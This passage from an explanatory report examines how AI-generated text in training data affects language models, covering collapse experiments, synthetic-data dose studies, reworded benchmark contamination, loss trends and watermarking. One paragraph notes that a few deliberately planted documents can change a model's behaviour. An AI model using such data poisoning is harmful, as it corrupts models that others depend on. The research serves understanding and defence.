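| Yes | Yes | 98.1% | 15.2% |
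| Yes | No | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| No | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rapid loss occurred only when both conditions were present, and it also changed the model itself. When the researchers gave the third-generation model a separate seed for each request, most of the variety returned, but 46 per cent of its texts still began with the dominant phrase. They found signs of the same fault in data released by a peer-reviewed collapse study of a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B.

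Giving each request its own seed did not make training on model output safe. Of eight models run this way, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, although their word variety stayed high. The seed fault also cannot explain the OPT-125m results, because those used beam search, which does not depend on random draws. The fault is mainly a hazard for developers who generate synthetic data in large batches. Text on the web comes from many people using many models, so it probably does not share a single stream of random numbers.

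### Replacing the data or adding to it

All these loops discard most or all of the earlier data after each generation, a set-up researchers call "replace". In the alternative, "accumulate", each generation's output is added to all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in a linear model, which can be solved exactly.

The first model learns a straight-line relationship between *d* inputs and an output from *T* examples, each containing random noise with variance σ². Its excess error, meaning its squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, is

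*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

The model then produces *T* new examples with fresh noise, and the next model trains on them. If these examples replace the old ones, each round adds its own error to those before it, and the *n*th model's error is

*E*ₙ = *n* × *E*₁.

If the data accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only a fraction 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives. Its noise shifts the model 1/*i* as far, and the squared error falls by a factor of *i*²:

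*E*ₙ = *E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *E*₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 *E*₁.

| Set-up | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, same amount of data each round | 10 × *E*₁ | 100 × *E*₁ |
| Replace, with ever larger synthetic datasets | 2.93 × *E*₁ | 5.19 × *E*₁ |
| Accumulate | 1.55 × *E*₁ | 1.63 × *E*₁ |

In the middle row, the model whose data are replaced each round gets as much data as the accumulating one, but its error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. The benefit of accumulation therefore does not come from quantity alone. Accumulation also keeps the original human data in the training set, which limits the error even though those data make up only a tenth of the set by the tenth round.

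The error stays bounded, but by round ten the accumulating model has trained on ten times as many examples as the first model and its error is 55 per cent higher. Ten times as much human data would have cut the error to about a tenth of *E*₁. In this setting, the extra synthetic examples do limited harm but cannot substitute for new observations.

The same contrast appears in the bell curve. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove that if the data accumulate, the expected variance settles at

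σ₀² × sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*).

When data accumulates at 100 values per round, 98.4 per cent of the variance survives indefinitely, compared with 37 per cent after 100 rounds of replacement. If the curve did not drift, a value three standard deviations above the mean would become about 8 per cent rarer with accumulation and nearly 4,000 times rarer with replacement.

Experiments with language models mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. For every model tested, error on the original stories rose when each new collection replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data were AI-generated. Kazdan and colleagues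 found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even under accumulation. The models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses, a loss of unusual cases that an average error may not reveal.

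### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that error stays bounded. It reports that if as little as one training example in 1,000 is synthetic, continuing to enlarge the training set may no longer improve the model. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, interprets the result to mean that even small amounts of synthetic data can fundamentally limit the benefits of scale.

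Their main result also comes from linear regression, under different assumptions. The training set mixes human and synthetic examples in fixed proportions and grows without limit. The synthetic examples follow a relationship that differs from the true one by a fixed amount, and the researchers test the model only on human data.

A simple average shows why progress stops. Suppose human measurements of some quantity average 10 and synthetic ones average 11. A mixture with 10 per cent synthetic data averages 10.1, and collecting a billion more measurements in the same proportions will not move it to 10. In the regression, the remaining error is approximately

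*p*² × *c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures the mismatch between synthetic and human data. At a share of 10 per cent, the error cannot fall below 1 per cent of *c*². At one example in 1,000, the floor is a millionth of *c*².

That floor matters more as the dataset grows. With *N* examples and *d* inputs, the ordinary error from limited data is about σ²*d*/*N*. If σ² and *c*² are equal, the floor equals the ordinary error at 1/*p*² examples per input, which is 100 at a 10 per cent share and a million at 0.1 per cent. The headline claim is therefore right about unlimited data but has little bearing on a real training set unless the mismatch is large.

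The two results are compatible because each comes from varying a different quantity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the amount of data per generation and increase the number of generations. In their model, synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models had too few examples, so this error shrinks if every generation gets more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the error in the synthetic data constant and increase the amount of data. A model's error could therefore stay bounded over any number of generations and still stop falling as its dataset grows.

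Some of the mismatch between AI-generated and human web text would probably remain however much data chatbots were trained on, because companies deliberately train them to write in a particular way. But Dohmatob and colleagues count every departure from the human pattern as an error. If human guides to pruning apple trees are usually muddled, a model that learns from a clear and correct AI-generated guide is marked down for it.

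Their theory also predicts that larger models degrade more when the mismatch is large. The trend can reverse beyond the "interpolation threshold", where a model has about as many adjustable parameters as training examples. Experiments with GPT-2 on simple stories broadly supported the theory. Giving human data more weight does not remove the floor. A more elaborate method of mixing in human data at every round can remove it, but only if the supply of human data grows at least as fast as the synthetic data. The rising share of AI-generated pages since 2022 suggests that the open web does not provide enough human data for this.

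### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions in three families, which concern error on human data, the shape of the model's output, and how much a model gains from more data. The table shows which definitions they judge the linear model to meet.

| Family | The model has collapsed if | Accumulate | Replace |
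|---|---|---|---|
| Error on human data | Error rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| Error on human data | Error rises at all | Yes | Yes |
| Error on human data | Error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Shape of the output | Variety shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| Shape of the output | Distinct kinds of data vanish or merge | No | No |
| Shape of the output | Rare data vanish | No | No |
| Shape of the output | Data appear that do not belong to the real distribution | No | No |
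| Value of more data | Error no longer falls with more data as it normally would | Yes | Yes |

(Schaeffer and colleagues also list the last definition under the shape of the output.)

Under accumulation, the error rises by up to 64 per cent and then levels off. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern counts as collapse, because some count any increase in error and others require unlimited growth. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on faces it had generated and found that a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round, then stopped rising. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

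Definitions of collapse also change within papers. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare data and late collapse as convergence on something unlike the original. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the Shumailov group's proof about bell curves, the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because rare values vanish. The OPT-125m experiment from 2023 fits another definition, since perplexity levelled off but the models had begun to produce text unlike the original data.

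Toxicologists avoid this problem by naming an endpoint, such as death, slower growth or failure to reproduce. A test of whether text is toxic to models would also need an endpoint. Average perplexity would be a reasonable one for general damage, but it could miss the loss of rare facts entirely.

### Many models learning from one another

Most collapse experiments follow one model and its descendants, whereas a web crawl collects the output of many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from one model to another whenever the second learns from the first. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of human data.

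A source is stable if it never changes, like a fixed body of human writing or a model that nobody retrains. Their main theorem shows that if the models in a group learn only from one another, with no direct or indirect link to a stable source, they all collapse. So does every model that learns from one of them, directly or through other models.

In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from both human data and one of the three. The fourth collapses even if most of its training data is human, because the isolated models' error grows without limit, and so does any fixed share of it. A model trained entirely on synthetic data is safe from collapse if that data comes from a model whose own sources are all stable.

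The theorem assumes that each link supplies at least a fixed share of the training data forever. In practice, a model that kept getting worse would probably lose its users, and filters would remove much of its output. Large developers also all train on human writing. The theorem is more relevant to small models fine-tuned on each other's output, with no further human data, and then used to publish text.

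*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a network in which every model keeps its own source of human data. A small disturbance in one model can spread to other models through the text it produces. The disturbance dies out if the combined effect of retraining and the network shrinks it on each pass. A low enough weight on synthetic data guarantees this. Experiments on artificial data and small images matched the analysis.

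However, the more the models learn from one another, the more alike they become, even if each started with different human data. In the bell-curve example, the separate chains together preserved the original range. A shared pool slows the narrowing of each model because each learns from more data, but it also erases the differences between models. Testing one model at a time would not detect this loss.

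### Checking synthetic data from outside

Developers can guard against collapse by keeping human data in the training set or by checking synthetic data before training on it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can prevent collapse with a verifier, a person or program that separates good examples from bad. They also propose a measure for predicting whether a verifier will work, and find that it correlates strongly with the trained model's performance.

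A verifier that makes many mistakes can still improve the training data. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 63 correct and 6 wrong, so 91 per cent of the new training data are correct. If it accepted wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, the share would stay at 70 per cent.

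The verifier must therefore contribute information that the generator lacks. A program that runs code or checks a proof does this, as does a human expert, but a model that shares the generator's misconceptions may not. The quality classifiers that developers apply to web pages may not either, since some reward an encyclopedic style, which a false page can have as easily as a true one.

Rejecting bad answers does not bring back missing ones. If a model has stopped mentioning a rare pruning disease, a verifier can approve everything the model writes without the disease ever reappearing, so someone has to look for such gaps. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin et al., 2025) analyses training on synthetic data as a form of boosting, a technique that builds a good predictor out of many weak ones by concentrating on the examples they get wrong. In the paper's experiments, focusing labelling on the hardest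 examples improved performance.

The evidence for verification is still limited. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues wrote in *Strong Model Collapse* that there was no rigorous study of how well such filtering works. Mathematics and code are also easier to check than ordinary web pages, and most AI-generated pages enter a crawl unchecked.

### Which experiments resemble practice

Schaeffer and colleagues judge collapse studies by how closely they match the way leading laboratories train models. They list five trends: computing power is growing, datasets are growing, data quality is improving, synthetic data are added to human data instead of replacing them, and the human share of the data is falling. The training datasets for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third.

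Replacement fits this description poorly, because training a model doesn't remove existing text from the web, and saved crawls preserve old human writing. Replacement does resemble some deliberate uses of synthetic data, such as repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers. The OPT-125m results are a serious concern for developers who do this without human data or an outside check.

Simple accumulation is closer to practice, but it requires every new model to train on everything ever collected. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of task, including training language models on TinyStories, the error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This setup is probably the closest available to a developer selecting a training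 set from many years of crawls, although real developers select for quality instead of at random.

Even this set-up leaves out the new human writing that appears every year. The linear model shows roughly how much that writing helps. Suppose each generation trains on a new dataset of the same size, with a share *q* from the previous model and the rest from people. Each round multiplies the inherited error by *q*², so the total settles at about *E*₁ / (1 − *q*²). If a third of the data are AI-generated, close to the highest estimate for English web pages, the error is 12.5 per cent above that of a model trained on human data alone. At 90 per cent, it is more than five times that of the human-only model.

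That estimate covers only random error. If every model also adds the same distortion *b* to its output, for instance through decoding, the bias settles at *qb* / (1 − *q*). This is half of *b* when a third of the data are AI-generated, and nine times *b* at 90 per cent. More data would reduce the random error but not the bias.

These figures make general collapse unlikely at present levels of AI-generated text. They also weaken Xie and Hu's claim that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. That is true of a chain of models trained only on its own output, but a developer who has kept human data can train a new model on it.

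Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data, which often harms minority groups, but they don't expect a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They cannot estimate how much will be lost or how quickly, because nearly all the work on accumulation has measured average error.

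## Harm at realistic doses

Studies of model collapse track chains of models and mostly measure average error. A developer training a single model needs to know how much AI-generated text in the training set would harm the model, and how. Toxicologists have a standard method for answering this kind of question.

### Dose and response

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a substance and plot the harm against the dose. The curve typically stays flat at low doses, then rises steeply and levels off. The highest tested dose with no detectable harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, and regulators divide it by a safety factor, often 100, to set a limit for people. Under REACH, regulators skip this step for PBT chemicals. If developers could find a no-effect level for text, they could keep the AI-generated share below it, and the case for acting on hazard alone would be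 much weaker.

A no-effect level depends on how sensitive the study is and which effect it measures. A study of ten rats, for example, will usually miss a harm that affects one rat in a hundred. For some substances, harm falls and then rises as the dose increases. People become ill with either too little or too much vitamin A.

The obvious measure of dose for text is the AI-generated share of the tokens in a training set. In a training set of fixed size, each AI-generated token replaces another token, so the effect depends partly on what the AI-generated text displaces. By contrast, a rat that swallows a milligram of pesticide can still eat its normal food.

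The right measure of dose also differs between kinds of harm.

| Harm | How to test for it | Most relevant measure of dose |
|---|---|---|
| Worse average performance | Error on unseen text, or average score on many tests | AI-generated share of the whole training set |
| Lost rare knowledge | Questions on subjects that few pages cover | Number of human-written pages left on each subject |
| False or skewed content | Accuracy or bias on a particular subject | Share of the pages on that subject that contain the error |
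| Inflated test scores | Gap between a public test and a fresh test of the same skill | Number of training examples that match test questions |

### Web text mixed with synthetic data

To measure the effect on average performance, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used web text from Common Crawl with little quality filtering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated three kinds of synthetic data to mix with the web text. It rewrote some web pages in clear, encyclopedic prose, rewrote others as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from keywords taken from the crawl.

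The endpoint was loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. For each mixture, the researchers fitted the curve

loss = *B* / *D*^β + *E*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *B* and β describe how quickly more data help, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the curves predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4 per cent.

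The table compares each mixture with web text alone, for models with a billion parameters.

| Synthetic data | All synthetic | Two-thirds synthetic | One-third synthetic | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as clear prose | No clear gain | Better | Better | About 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No clear gain | Better | Better | About 50% in small runs, 30% in larger ones |
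| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A training set made entirely of synthetic data had no clear advantage. The best share is known only roughly, because the search for it tested ten shares from 0 to 100 per cent but none between 20 and 50, although the main experiments did include 33 per cent.

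Harm appeared mainly with the textbook chapters. When they made up a third of the training set, they did harm in short runs but helped in long ones, so the effect of that dose depended on the amount of data. When they made up two-thirds, results were worse than with web text alone.

These results seem to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, in which any fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Kang and colleagues estimated a lower *E* for every mixture than for web text alone. This may be because Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the human data match the test exactly, whereas a raw web crawl does not match a test made of Wikipedia articles and other selected prose. Mixing two sources can then reduce the error if they differ from the test in opposite directions. Suppose the test calls for an average of 10, web text averages 9 and rewritten pages average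 12. The squared error is 1 with web text alone and 4 with rewritten pages alone, but 0 with a mixture of two-thirds web text and one-third rewritten pages, which averages exactly 10.

The explanation that the faults cancel is unproven, and the one relevant measurement counts against its simplest version. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that the raw crawl was closer to the test texts than the synthetic data were. If the faults do cancel, they must be in something other than word choice, such as how clearly the text is organised.

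It is also unsettled whether larger models tolerate more synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that a two-thirds share of rewritten pages became slightly worse than a one-third share as models grew, and they predict from fitted curves that very large models trained only on rewritten pages will do worse than models trained on web text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that large models have enough spare capacity to absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the useful part, but they were discussing low-quality data in general and did not test synthetic data. Both could be right, because a large model can average out random junk but will learn a consistent distortion more faithfully than a small one.

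### Why rewriting can help

A language model's output can improve on human writing as training data, even though the model knows only what it learned from its own training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions, the generator and the source pages separately, so their results can show where the improvement comes from. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, normally half web text and half rewritten pages. They then compared the models by their average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

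In one comparison, a model rewrote pages as step-by-step tutorials. The source pages and the accompanying web text had either high or low educational value, as rated by the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poor pages only | 8.83 |
| Tutorials from poor pages, plus poor pages | 9.63 |
| Good pages only | 11.82 |
| Tutorials from poor pages, plus good pages | 12.99 |
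| Tutorials from good pages, plus poor pages | 13.61 |
| Tutorials from good pages, plus good pages | 14.30 |

Rewriting helped in every case, but it could not make up for a lack of good material. When both halves came from poor pages, the score rose by only 0.8 points. The final score was at least 3.3 points higher when either half came from good pages than when both came from poor ones.

The generator apparently adds little knowledge of its own; the source page probably supplies the facts, and the generator only has to present them competently. When Niklaus and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 models turn pages into mathematical problems, the 1-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the 27-billion-parameter model (15.31 against 14.76). Kang and colleagues similarly found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion gave no further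 improvement. If the benefit came from the generator's knowledge, the largest models should have done best.

This would explain why the textbook chapters did worse. For example, an orchard owner might write a rambling forum post about a pear tree that died after late pruning. A model that rewrites the post can keep this observation and remove the clutter. If the model receives only the keyword "pruning", it can write a tidy chapter, but the chapter will contain what the model already associated with pruning and not the owner's observation.

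The form of the rewritten text also matters. Rewriting good pages as mathematical problems raised the score 3.5 points above that of the originals. A Wikipedia-style paraphrase gained 1.3 points, and extracting the facts into dense passages gained nothing. Quality filters tend to favour an encyclopedic style, so the rewritten pages they rate highly may not be the ones that help most.

Neater synthetic data can produce worse models. Niklaus and colleagues had two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, write mathematical problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000, all of Qwen 3's outputs had both parts, whereas only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Averaged over four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's data scored 16.55 and those trained on Qwen 3's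 scored 14.49. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, although SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting, which may explain part of it.

The two studies found different best doses. Niklaus and colleagues found that every synthetic share from 10 to 90 per cent beat their baseline, with the best results between 60 and 80 per cent. Kang and colleagues put the best share at about 30 per cent. Different instructions and web text account for some of this difference, and the choice of tests may also contribute. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary prose, whereas many of Niklaus and colleagues' tests consist of short questions, and rewritten pages often contain questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of a gain may reflect familiarity with the test format.

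### Text that nobody made for training

All the synthetic text in both groups' experiments was generated specifically to train models, much of it by rewriting known web pages, rather than collected from the web by a crawler. An AI-generated page on the web may come from any model, may be based on nothing more than a keyword, and may exist only to carry advertisements. In that respect, much of it probably resembles the textbook chapters more than the rewritten pages, though it comes from many more models and people sometimes correct it before publishing it.

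Whether AI-generated text does harm could depend on what it replaces. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model entirely on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and similar material. It scored 10.33, compared with 8.83 for the model trained on the poor web pages and 11.82 for the one trained on the good ones. By that measure, a training set would improve if synthetic textbooks replaced spam and get worse if they replaced well-written pages.

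The history of open datasets also offers some indirect evidence. Patel and Han trained small models on public collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With the newer collections, a model needed a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same test score, while improvements to the models themselves reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection predates ChatGPT, so the later ones almost certainly contain more AI-generated text. Better data selection has evidently outweighed any harm from that text. But Patel and Han did not measure the AI-generated share, and a 2025 collection without AI-generated text might have been better still.

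A direct test would train models on human-written and AI-generated pages mixed in different proportions, with the pages taken from one crawl and matched by subject and length. The experimenter should run it once with AI-generated pages replacing human-written ones and once with them added, because only the second version would separate the effect of the AI-generated text from the effect of losing human-written text.

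Detector errors would probably make the experiment underestimate any effect. In a crawl that is 24 per cent AI-generated, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.955 would produce a "human" pile that was about 8 per cent AI-generated and an "AI" pile that was about 17 per cent human. An experiment meant to compare 0 with 100 per cent AI-generated text would therefore compare about 8 with 83 per cent. Pages from before 2022 would make a cleaner human pile, but they would also differ from the AI pile in age and subject.

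### Losses that an average hides

A training set can raise a model's average score while making the model worse at some tasks. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on pages rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over the best web collection, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, from 9.25 to 7.66. The average still rose comfortably. Adding ordinary web text to the synthetic data recovered much of the lost common sense, presumably because people describe everyday events in passing and rewriting that focuses on facts leaves them out.

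Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found a similar split between skills. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it had written itself, with answers checked by a stronger model. They then used its right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems to estimate its mastery of separate skills. The model had improved at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and had become worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak. The main comparison shows only some of the skills, so one cannot tell from it how common the pattern is.

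Averages from their other experiments show how easily a developer could miss it. Two standard methods of training on self-written questions raised three small models' average scores across four tests by 0.1 to 0.5 points. When the researchers instead aimed new questions at each model's weak points and kept those on which its answers were uncertain, the two Qwen models gained 1.8 and 2.0 points, more than from human-written data.

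None of these experiments tests rare facts directly. Suppose 1 per cent of the questions in a test concern facts that few pages mention, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The overall score would drop by only 0.2 points. When Niklaus and colleagues repeated training with different random starting points, scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so a 0.2-point drop in a single run would look like chance, even though the dose had halved the model's accuracy on rare facts.

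For rare knowledge there may be no safe threshold at all if the size of the training set is fixed. Suppose a randomly chosen set would contain four pages, on average, about an uncommon disease of apple trees. If AI-generated text that never mentions the disease takes up a share *q* of the set, the expected number of pages falls to 4(1 − *q*), and the chance that none remains is

*e*^(−4(1 − *q*)).

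That chance is 1.8 per cent with no AI-generated text, 2.7 per cent when AI-generated text makes up 10 per cent of the data, and 13.5 per cent when it makes up 50 per cent. The chance starts to rise as soon as AI-generated text replaces any human pages. A developer can avoid this loss by adding AI-generated text without removing human text, or by making sure to keep pages on unusual subjects.

### Reworded test questions

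Some text makes a model look better than it is without damaging it. Developers judge models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well without having the skill they test. Developers therefore search their training sets for copies. These searches usually miss reworded copies, which language models can easily produce.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They searched 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, 260 gigabytes of text in total. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For instance, one test question asks for a program that flattens a list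 containing other lists, and the training data include a program that does this with different variable names and a different method.

Every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one such duplicate, as did at least 76 per cent of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. The usual cleaning methods match strings of characters or words, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. The duplicates need not be AI-generated, since people have been writing programs for tasks like flattening lists for decades.

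To estimate a realistic dose, the researchers took the 0.1 per cent of training examples most similar to each MBPP question and found that about 40 per cent of them were true duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then tested that dose on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories such as murder mysteries. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, including four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on 125 other MuSR questions, which had no reworded versions, than models trained without the duplicates.

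The models had apparently learned something about MuSR in general, but it was unclear whether they had become better at reasoning. The Olmo model's score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat. This is weak evidence that its reasoning had not improved, because Olmo was hardly better than guessing at those puzzles to begin with.

The dose may be less realistic than it sounds. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data, so they used the rate from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common in any collection of code. Four duplicates of each of 125 questions are also 500 examples, or 5 per cent of the fine-tuning set. In the Olmo model, the effect had not appeared after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the comparison model getting worse.

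Results on other benchmarks differed. Reworded puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic test, did not raise scores, and one heavily altered version lowered them by more than 8 points. Reworded MBPP questions raised the score on unseen MBPP questions by 7 points, but also raised the score on a separate programming test from 55 to 67 per cent. This suggests that the model became better at programming and that the MBPP gain was not all inflation.

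Leading developers face this problem as well. OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that it had dropped the widely used programming benchmark because some tests were flawed and questions had leaked into training data.

Inflated scores make the other harms harder to detect. If AI-generated text lowers a model's real ability by 5 points and reworded test questions add 10, the published score rises by 5. Some of the evidence that synthetic data help could be inflated in the same way. Niklaus and colleagues found fewer leaked test questions in their rewritten pages than in the original web pages (735 documents per billion tokens against 841), but they searched for matching strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of check almost useless against rewording.

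### The record of the leading models

If AI-generated text were seriously damaging leading models, their pretraining progress should have stalled or reversed as the text spread. Developers rarely publish the relevant figures, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to agree on shared safety standards, and released OpenAI's own record as a first step.

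To calculate a model's loss, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text it had not seen, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Aubard (2026) reports, in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed newer model. These figures correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the newer model.

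*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to a chart in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

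*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from the delayed research all at once. This is a likelier explanation than pollution from AI-generated text, which spread across the web during the slow years but continued to spread in 2026, when loss fell fastest.

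The size of the acceleration is somewhat uncertain. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises by 11 per cent. An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden some early progress, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

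The record is strong evidence against general damage, at least to the ability it measures. It cannot show that AI-generated text is harmless, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that text those models trained on or how well they would have done without it. OpenAI can also filter its crawls, use older ones and add its own data.

The test measures very little rare knowledge, because its text is OpenAI's own computer code. A model could forget an uncommon apple disease without becoming any worse at predicting code. Even a test on general prose would barely detect such forgetting. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on rare facts, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, which makes the right answer about 150 times less probable. The average loss would rise by 0.00005. At the 2026 rate of improvement, OpenAI would offset that increase in about three hours.

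### Potency and what predicts harm

Toxicologists call a substance potent if a small dose has a large effect. Most individual web pages have very little potency, because a model learns from so many others. But a small number of deliberately planted documents can change a model's behaviour, and the number needed barely rises as the training set grows. A safe level expressed as a percentage cannot account for this, because if the training set grows tenfold and the number of planted documents stays the same, their share falls to a tenth while most of the effect remains.

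Honest mistakes can also be concentrated enough to matter. Suppose 20 AI-generated pages give the wrong pruning month for an obscure variety of pear. They make up only two parts in a billion of a training set of 10 billion pages, but if only 25 of those pages discuss that pear, they are 80 per cent of the training data about it. Twenty pages with a similar mistake about apple trees in general would have little effect among thousands of correct ones.

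Dose alone therefore does not predict harm. A model can improve even when rewritten pages make up a third of its training set, but a few pages can mislead it about a single subject, such as a pear. To predict the effect of a batch of AI-generated text, a developer would need to know whether its content came from a good source or had passed an independent check, how varied it is, what data it replaces, and how much other text covers the same subjects. To predict whether the batch would inflate test scores, the developer would also have to compare its meaning with that of the test questions.

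Most of this information is missing from the text. A paragraph about pears looks the same whether its author spoke to an orchard owner or worked only from a keyword, and what it displaces depends on the rest of the training set. Variety is the easiest property to measure from a sample of a model's output, for instance by counting how many texts open with the same words, but it is a poor substitute for the octanol test that chemists use to predict bioaccumulation. Niklaus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 between how uniform a generator's output was and how well models trained on it performed, so uniformity accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in performance.

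## Watermarks, labels and dated archives: knowing where text came from

A chemist can test river water for DDT with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. DDT gives the same pattern of fragments whichever factory made it. There is no equivalent test for AI-generated text, because the characters need not bear any trace of their origin. The sentence "Prune apple trees in late winter" is the same whether a gardener typed it or a language model generated it.

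Detectors such as Open Pangram use style to guess where a text came from, and researchers can only estimate their error rates. Better evidence has to be created when the text is written or soon after. A model's provider can hide a pattern in the wording, software can attach a signed record to a file, and an archive can show that a text existed by a certain date.

### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known way of hiding a pattern in wording. It works while the model is choosing each token:

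1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest. A different previous token gives a different split.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the token's odds against any red token by *e*^δ.
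4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again.

The push is strong only where several next tokens are plausible. If the green tokens have a combined probability of 50 per cent, a δ of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. If the obvious next word is red and the green tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, the same δ raises it to only 0.7 per cent.

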